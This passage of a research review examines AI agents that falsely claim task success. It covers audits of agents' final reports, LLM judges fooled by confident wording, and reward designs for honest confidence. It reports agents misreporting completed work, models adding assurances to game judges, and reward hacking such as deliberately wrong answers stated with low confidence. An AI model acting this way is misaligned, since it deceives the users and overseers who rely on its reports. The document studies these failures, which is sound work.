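Advani identified false success by looking for phrases such as "successfully" and "all set" in the final message. A manual check of 200 failures agreed with the labels 91.5% of the time. But a fifth of all the failures were ambiguous, because the message contained phrases for both success and honest failure, or for neither, so the true share of false successes could be higher.

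False success made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks, but 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check independently whether the problem was fixed. This fits the idea that overclaims are more common where nobody can check them, but the evidence comes from a single set of tasks with only 15 false successes, and telecom support may differ from airline and retail support in other ways.

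Advani also reports a much higher figure, 75.8% of failures, for coding agents on the AppWorld test. This counts only failed runs in which the agent had explicitly recorded success or failure. It covers two agent designs and models of the GPT-4o generation, so it is out of date as a description of today's agents.

Advani showed five LLM judges the records of tau2-bench runs and measured how well they could tell false successes from real ones. Given one of each, the best combination of judge and prompt picked out the false success 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving that judge the full task specification, which even the agent hadn't seen, didn't help.

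The judges treated confident closing messages as evidence that the task was complete. Advani compared false successes with honest failures, where the agent had said that it couldn't do what the customer wanted. Neither kind of run had completed the task, but in 70% to 82% of comparisons, depending on the judge and prompt, the judge rated the honest run as more likely to have failed.

This is the closest evidence so far that claiming to have finished scores higher than admitting otherwise, which is one premise of the argument about closing summaries. It covers only automated graders, and it compares different runs, so the honest agents may have failed more visibly. In a small further test that partly addresses this second limitation, Advani rewrote honest closing messages in a confident style, and the judges changed their verdicts in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

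Confident wording doesn't fully explain the judges' errors, because they did no better on AppWorld, where agents write no closing message. There they seemed to give credit for long sequences of actions, whether or not any of the actions had changed anything. The judges were also older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer judges resisted confident wrong answers well in Yin and colleagues' experiment, but they could draw on facts they already knew, while the judges in this study had to find the evidence in a long record.

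### Audits of final reports

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents create, extend or improve other AI agents, then checked each coding agent's final report against the logs, the files it delivered and the feedback it had received. This evidence contradicted 6 of the 42 reports on newly created agents and 3 of the 19 on improved ones, about 15% altogether.

All nine false reports came from the 40 that claimed completion, so a little over a fifth of those claims were false. The other 21 reports admitted partial completion or failure, and none of them conflicted with the record.

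GPT-5.6 Sol once reported that its finished program produced the right output on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. In another example, Qwen3.6 reported that its web-research agent was validated and that all its citations resolved. One round earlier, the grader had found no matching citations and scored both practice cases 5 out of 100.

Some of the agents that the builders delivered also overclaimed. Wang and colleagues examined 33 extended agents and found that 13 of them, in at least one of six test cases, reported something that their own logs or files contradicted. One said it had applied a change exactly once, but the log showed that it had never applied the change.

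The audit counted a report as false only if it contradicted the builder's own record. Many accurate reports must have left a false impression, because the builders saw only a couple of practice cases and often fitted what they built to those. Eleven of the newly created agents scored at least 90 out of 100 on practice cases but averaged 9.9 on hidden ones. A builder could therefore accurately write "Both practice cases pass" about an agent that hardly worked.

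### What developers report

AI developers have begun to measure how often their models overstate what they did. According to Smyth and colleagues, the system cards (safety reports) that Anthropic published for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims that a task was completed, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviour OpenAI found in coding traffic.

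Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a commercial blog's guide to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those two models, reports a rate of dishonest code summaries of 4.6% for the new generation and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 misled its reader in 40% of all runs. The two results needn't conflict, since a model's rate depends on how often a test produces problems that an honest report would have to disclose. But they suggest that a large improvement on a developer's own measure may not carry over to long file reviews.

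Newer models aren't always more honest. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often follows system-prompt instructions to lie. This differs from the failing in OverclaimBench, where nobody asked the agents to say anything untrue.

Scores from different system cards can also be hard to compare. OpenAI updated some of the alignment tests in its card for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and put the model's results on the new versions in an appendix.

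### Conclusions that go beyond the evidence

An agent can describe everything it did accurately and still conclude too much from it. Of the overstated claims of success that Yang and colleagues classified, 56 treated a partial result as proof of something larger. In one case, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the program the plugin had to work with. The test succeeded in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the next attempt.

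Another 25 claims presented a possible cause as an established one. In one case, an app was playing no sound, and a subagent suggested that one part of the audio system might not be receiving any. In its final report, the agent stated as fact that this part carried no audio, although later tests didn't settle the question.

Models also overstate findings when they summarize scientific papers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for broadened conclusions, such as when "the drug reduced pain in 60 older patients" becomes "the drug reduces pain". Most of the models broadened conclusions even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

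People also overgeneralise when they summarise research, but less often. The odds that a model's summary contained a broad generalisation were 4.85 times the odds for a summary written by a person. For example, if 20% of the human summaries had contained one, about 55% of the models' summaries would have. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, though all ten models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

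A rater's dislike of hedges wouldn't directly explain these broader conclusions, because a phrase like "in 60 older patients" identifies whom the researchers studied and expresses no doubt. Raters might still prefer the version without it, which is shorter and sounds more useful, particularly if they haven't read the paper. But a model could also have learned this wording from press releases and news stories in its training text, where "the drug reduces pain" is an ordinary way to report a trial.

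## Changes to ratings and rewards that reduce overstatement

The best remedy for overstatement depends on its cause. If raters overlook errors in confident answers, they need a better way to check those answers, but better checking won't help if the reward model has a bias that the raters don't share. Developers can also reward a model directly for stating its confidence accurately or for reporting its work honestly. Researchers have tried most of these remedies only on small models, and some of the remedies can make other problems worse.

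### Better ratings

Asking raters to look for errors before they score an answer is an easy change to make. In Hosking and colleagues' study, errors lowered scores more when the people scoring had checked for them first, probably because a factual error is hard to ignore once you have marked it. But this can't help with errors that raters miss, and the raters reported far fewer errors in assertive texts than the researchers did. The researchers also didn't train a model on these scores, so the effect on an assistant's tone is unknown.

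One study suggests giving raters precise instructions and several examples, and training a knowledgeable group of raters, but says this would probably solve only part of the problem. The study didn't test whether these changes would help raters find more errors.

Giving raters better information might help more than training them. In the EMBER experiment, nine people who had an answer key judged hedged and plain answers about equally well. A fact-checking tool could partly replace an answer key, but raters also need time to use it. Hosking and colleagues' raters could search the web, but their pay gave them little reason to.

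Raters could also be allowed to say that they can't judge a pair. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that answers to opinion surveys change dramatically when people can choose "I don't know", because many of them had no real opinion. Suppose raters compare direct and hedged versions of 100 answers, 60 of which are right, and can check only half of them. When they can't check, they choose the direct version, since the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The direct version then wins 80 comparisons: the 30 in which raters checked the answer and found it right, and all 50 in which they couldn't check. In 20 of those 80, the raters have rewarded a wrong answer for sounding sure.

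If the raters could skip the pairs they can't check, 50 labels would remain. The direct version would win 30 and the hedged version 20, so the hedged version's share of wins would match the share of answers that are wrong. But the developer would lose half of the labels, and the rest wouldn't cover the questions that raters find hardest to check. The reward model would have to extrapolate from easier questions to score hedges on those.

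Developers can also remove unreliable raters, which can change the training data a lot. When Ghafouri and colleagues excluded people who gave inconsistent answers from a dataset of judgements about harm, the majority verdict reversed on 18.6% of prompts and the average rating moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. But a rater who rejects every answer containing "I think" is consistent and would pass a consistency check. Developers could find such raters by including test pairs of answers that differ only in a hedge and for which the correct choice is known.

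### Repairing the reward model

Leng and colleagues developed two ways to stop a reward model from favouring high confidence scores. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. They took answer pairs from existing preference data, made two copies of each answer, and added a random high confidence score to one copy and a random low score to the other. They then trained the reward model to minimize the average of:

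−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

The first term in the reward model's training loss teaches it to score a chosen answer higher when the answer states high confidence, and the second teaches it to score a rejected answer higher when the answer states low confidence. This saves money because it uses the raters' choices instead of an answer key to judge correctness. But if raters chose a wrong answer for its confident tone, that answer will earn extra reward for stating high confidence.

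The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. The training program removes the confidence score from the answer, gets a reward r̂ for what remains, and calculates:

r = r̂ + w × (r̂ − Δ) × (s − 0.5)

Here s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, Δ is a running average of recent rewards, and w sets the size of the adjustment. With Δ = 0 and w = 2, the value Leng and colleagues used, a poor answer with r̂ = −1 receives a reward of −1.8 when the model states a confidence of 0.9 and −0.2 when it states 0.1. A good answer with r̂ = 1 receives 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.2 at 0.1.

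PPO-C discourages confidence in poor answers, but it doesn't reward a model for stating its exact chance of being right. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of giving the good answer and a 30% chance of giving the poor one. The average r̂ is 0.4, so the average adjustment is 2 × 0.4 × (s − 0.5). This is largest when s is 1, so the model gets the highest average reward by claiming to be certain. If its chance of giving the good answer were 40%, it would get the highest average reward by claiming no confidence.

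On CommonsenseQA, where Llama 3 8B answered without step-by-step reasoning, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.17 after ordinary PPO, 0.12 after PPO-M and 0.05 after PPO-C. Accuracy stayed between 76% and 77%. Neither PPO-M nor PPO-C made the model's confidence scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a right answer had a higher score than a wrong one was 58% after both ordinary PPO and PPO-C, and 56% after PPO-M. The model had mostly become less confident overall, which helps readers judge how far to trust it in general but not which answers to check.

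Neither method greatly reduced the model's general usefulness. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, Llama scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. On the harder Arena-Hard test, it scored 14.6, 14.1 and 13.7 respectively. MT-Bench scores tended to fall as more of the training prompts asked for a confidence score, so developers can't add such requests everywhere without making the model somewhat less useful.

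A later comparison in *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) was less favourable. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, PPO-M had an ECE of 0.33 and PPO-C had 0.36, while asking an ordinary Llama 3 8B for its confidence gave 0.35. The PPO-M and PPO-C models also answered fewer questions correctly, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it suggests that the gains depend heavily on the questions.

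Fein and colleagues repaired reward models without retraining them. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", did the same for direct versions, and subtracted one average from the other. After scaling, the difference gives a direction p that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the list h for each new answer:

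h′ = h − α × (p · h) × p

The product p · h measures how far h extends in the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that to remove. If h were (3, 4) and p were (1, 0), setting α to 1 would leave (0, 4). The reward model calculates its score from what is left, so the part that was removed no longer affects the score.

After the repair, each of the five reward models preferred the direct version when it had ranked the answers correctly and the hedged version when it hadn't. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The repair also changed the models' choices between answers unlike those used to build it. Where the original and repaired models disagreed, GPT-5.1 judged that the repaired models had chosen answers expressing more uncertainty.

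The same technique was harder to use on confidence labels ("low", "medium" and "high"). For Skywork's Qwen3 8B model, the correlation between the preferred label and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with α at 1, then fell to about 0.01 with α at 1.5. For the Llama-based Skywork model, which started with the highest correlation, setting α to 1 cut it from 0.35 to 0.13. The direction seems to carry some information about correctness as well as bias, and removing too much of it removes both. A developer would therefore need questions with known answers to choose the strength for each reward model.

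### Rewards for accurate confidence

When a program can check the answer, developers can avoid the reward model's bias by rewarding accurate confidence directly. A common way to do so is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. For a stated confidence q, it is:

Brier score = (q − a)²

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, so a developer subtracts the score from the reward. A model with a probability p of being right gets an average score of:

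p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The Brier score is the squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If the model states confidence q and has a probability p of being right, its average score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Changing q doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, its average score is 0.21 when it states 70%, 0.25 when it states 90%, and 0.30 when it states 100%. Without the squaring, the average would be 0.42 at a stated confidence of 70% and 0.30 at 100%, so the model would do better to exaggerate.

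Used alone, though, the Brier score has a serious flaw. A model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solved this by adding one point for a right answer. The average reward for a model that states its true confidence is then:

p − p × (1 − p) = p²

This increases with p, so the model earns the most by giving its best answer and being honest about it.

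The combined reward is closely related to the earlier tests that deduct points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a model should answer only when it is more than t sure. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that averaging the scores from such tests over different thresholds t also produces rewards that encourage both accuracy and honest confidence. Giving each threshold a weight of 2(1 − t) produces exactly Damani and colleagues' reward. Stating 70% confidence is then like answering in every test with a threshold below 70% and abstaining in the rest.

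Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked information it needed. The model wrote out its reasoning and answer, then analysed its uncertainty and stated a confidence. They compared this with training on correctness alone, and tested each model with and without the written analysis:

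| Training reward | Written analysis | Accuracy | ECE | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 63.0% | 0.37 | 92 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 62.3% | 0.34 | 224 |
| Correctness and Brier score | No | 61.7% | 0.09 | 113 |
| Correctness and Brier score | Yes | 62.1% | 0.03 | 249 |

With correctness as the only reward, accuracy and expected calibration error add up to 100%, which suggests that the model reported full confidence almost every time. Asking it to think about its uncertainty barely helped. Most of the improvement came from changing the reward, which lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The written analysis improved calibration further but more than doubled output length.

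The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six sets of questions that the model hadn't trained on, average ECE was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training on correctness alone, and 0.21 with the Brier score added, which is still a large error. On some of these questions, the model gave incompatible answers in different attempts, with confidences adding up to more than 100%.

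Bani-Harouni and colleagues used a logarithmic score instead. If the model states confidence q, its reward is log(q) for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. The model also earns the most on average under this score by reporting its actual confidence, but extreme overconfidence is penalized much more harshly. A wrong answer loses 1.2 points at 70% confidence and 4.6 points at 99%, whereas the Brier penalty only doubles, from 0.49 to 0.98. To stop the model from giving wrong answers on purpose, they had it answer first and then trained only the confidence it stated afterward.

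On TriviaQA, this reduced Llama 3 8B's ECE from 0.35 to 0.02 and left accuracy at 63%. The chance that a right answer had a higher confidence score than a wrong one rose from 59% to 86%, so unlike PPO-C, this method helped show which answers to check. Training also reduced ECE on medical exam questions, from 0.45 to 0.11. On CommonsenseQA, ECE hardly changed (0.28 before and 0.29 after), although the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better.

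Tan and colleagues compared several reward functions and confirmed that a bad choice can ruin a model. These are the shares of questions that Qwen 2.5 3B answered correctly after training on another version of HotpotQA with missing information:

| Training reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
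| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the Brier score alone, the model learned to give wrong answers and report low confidence in them. Doubling the Brier penalty changes the average reward for an honest model to p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), where p is its chance of being right. This reward is negative when p is below 50%. A model with a 30% chance of being right would lose 0.12 points on average by trying, but could get zero by writing "Unknown" with no confidence. This explains why accuracy fell most on the hard questions. The same reward did almost no damage on one set of maths problems but reduced accuracy to almost zero on another, so a developer who tested on only one set could easily miss the problem.

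A developer can also choose whether a reward tolerates overconfidence or underconfidence more. Tan and colleagues ordered several rewards along this scale and found that the trained models were mostly overconfident or underconfident as predicted. Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence. The most cautious reward produced well-calibrated confidence on one set of maths problems. On a harder set, though, the model trained with it got 33% of the easy problems right, compared with 53% for a reward based on correctness alone.

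These methods require a program that can check whether an answer is right, so they work best where human raters are least needed. Where no such program exists, Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest using an LLM judge or a reward model, but the judge's own bias towards confident answers could then reintroduce overstatement. The experiments also trained only the models' numerical confidence ratings, so a model that learns to write "Confidence: 60%" may still phrase the answer above it as if there were no doubt. The models were small, with about two to nine billion parameters.

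### Rewards for honest reports

OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that it couldn't complete. Honesty is easy to grade on such tasks because the developers already know that any claim of success is false, so a grader can reward the model for admitting failure without inspecting its work. GPT-5 gave deceptive responses less often than o3 on tasks of this kind.

This training may not carry over to work that a model could have finished, since the later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6% of the OverclaimBench reviews they left incomplete. A model could learn to say "I couldn't open the image" when a tool fails without learning to say "I stopped after 28 files". The training may still have made these reports less misleading, but OverclaimBench can't measure that effect because it didn't test versions of the same models without the training.

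A developer could extend the idea to long tasks that are possible to finish. In a file review, a program can count the files the agent opened and compare that number with the one the agent reports in its summary. An honest partial review would have to receive a higher reward than a false claim of completion but a lower reward than a complete review. If partial and complete reviews received the same reward, the agent could open one file, admit that it had stopped there, and still receive the full reward.

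Most reports contain claims that are harder to check than a file count, so the grader needs to compare them with the record of the work. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a program that uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out each claim in a coding agent's report, find the relevant part of the record, and decide whether the record supports the claim. Their classification of common false claims guides the search. For comparison, they gave the same model the same reports and records and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims.

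| Measure | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Share of objections that were justified | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 combines accuracy on faithful and unfaithful claims into one score with a maximum of 100%. The test covered 2,356 claims in 409 reports. Both methods had the full record, so access to the evidence isn't enough if the grader doesn't check each claim.

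A detector this accurate could make overclaiming score lower than honesty. In the earlier file review example, an undetected overclaim scored 5, a detected one scored 1, and an honest disclosure scored 3.5. If the grader caught 87% of overclaims, the average overclaim would score 5 − 4 × 0.87 = 1.52. The average would stay below 3.5 even if the developer checked only 44% of reports, chosen at random.

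False alarms would still cause some trouble. FaithDetector flagged 2.2% of the faithful claims. If its mistakes were independent, it would flag at least one claim in about one in eight entirely faithful reports with six claims. In one case, an agent reported that installing some software packages had created a file listing their exact versions. The file hadn't existed before, and a successful installation normally creates it, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. An agent trained on such false alarms might run pointless checks or stop mentioning ordinary results.

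Yang and colleagues haven't tested the detector as a training reward, and they warn that agents may learn to evade it. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learned to predict the output of software tools. The model began adding assurances of success, which raised the judge's scores without making its predictions more accurate. In SALMON, another project, an assistant learned to end its answers by calling them helpful or perfect, so the developers had to add a rule against it judging its own work.

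Yang and colleagues recommend scoring an agent's report separately from the work it describes. A grader could see the same work described in an overstated report, a faithful one and an overly cautious one. The score for the work should be the same each time, while the faithful report should get the highest score for honesty. The cautious version matters because an agent could avoid every false claim by saying almost nothing. In one of their cases, an agent said it had added a pop-up hint in seven places, but in one place it had only imported the necessary code. A good correction would name that place and still report the other six as done.

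Agents could also make their reports easier to check by showing the evidence beside each claim. One agent ran a code checker, kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.", and reported "All clean." That line shows only that the check ran, and a later check found a formatting error. A rater who saw the line next to the claim would have had a better chance of noticing that it didn't support the claim, though Yang and colleagues haven't tested whether showing the evidence changes what people accept.

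### Side effects

Any reward for doubt can teach a model to hedge too much. InstructGPT's answer about the pumpkin and the cannonball is an early example of such hedging. Fein and colleagues' repair made reward models more favourable to hedging in general, though less so when the models ranked the answers correctly. The Brier score protects better against excessive hedging, because a model that knows the answer loses reward by expressing doubt. For example, it loses 0.25 points if it states 50% confidence in an answer it knows is right.

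Accurate statements of confidence also help little if readers ignore or misunderstand them. Players in the trivia game responded well to perfectly reliable hedges, but in the experiment with medical questions, seeing the model's uncertainty didn't always prompt people to check. A developer who trains a model to state its confidence as a number would therefore need to test both whether the numbers are accurate and how readers use them.

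Removing one bias can make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama 3.2 3B with a penalty for long answers, a common remedy for reward models that favour length. With the largest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence scores also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU didn't change, so a developer who tested only on those would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

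A penalty on length probably discourages hedges because they take up space. If the reward model also gives confident answers higher scores, dropping the hedges raises the reward in two ways. In the experiment, RLHF without the length penalty left both confidence and accuracy at the starting model's level. Ordinary RLHF therefore doesn't always raise a model's stated confidence, even with one of the Skywork reward models that strongly favored direct answers in Fein and colleagues' tests.

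Lamparth and colleagues argue that developers usually can't tell whether they have removed a reward model's bias or only shifted it. Developers typically test a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers, but training pushes the assistant towards new kinds of answer that may be rare in that set. The paper proves that no score based only on the fixed set can always distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias or lowers quality, even if the testers know the true value of every answer. The proof constructs four starting models with identical test results but different outcomes after training.

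A review of 30 published repairs found none with enough evidence to rule out a shift to another bias. Twelve improved quality after training or selection, but their developers hadn't measured enough other features. The repairs may have worked, but nobody had checked thoroughly. The criticism also applies to Fein and colleagues' uncertainty repair, which three of the reviewers helped to develop, because its tests used fixed answers.

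Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the repaired reward model to train at least two different starting models, then measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of their answers as well as accuracy. A version that takes less computation is to have each starting model write many answers to a prompt and keep the one the reward model scores highest. If the chosen answers contain more hedges but are also longer or more flattering than those chosen before the repair, the repair has probably replaced some of the bias toward confidence with a bias toward length or flattery.
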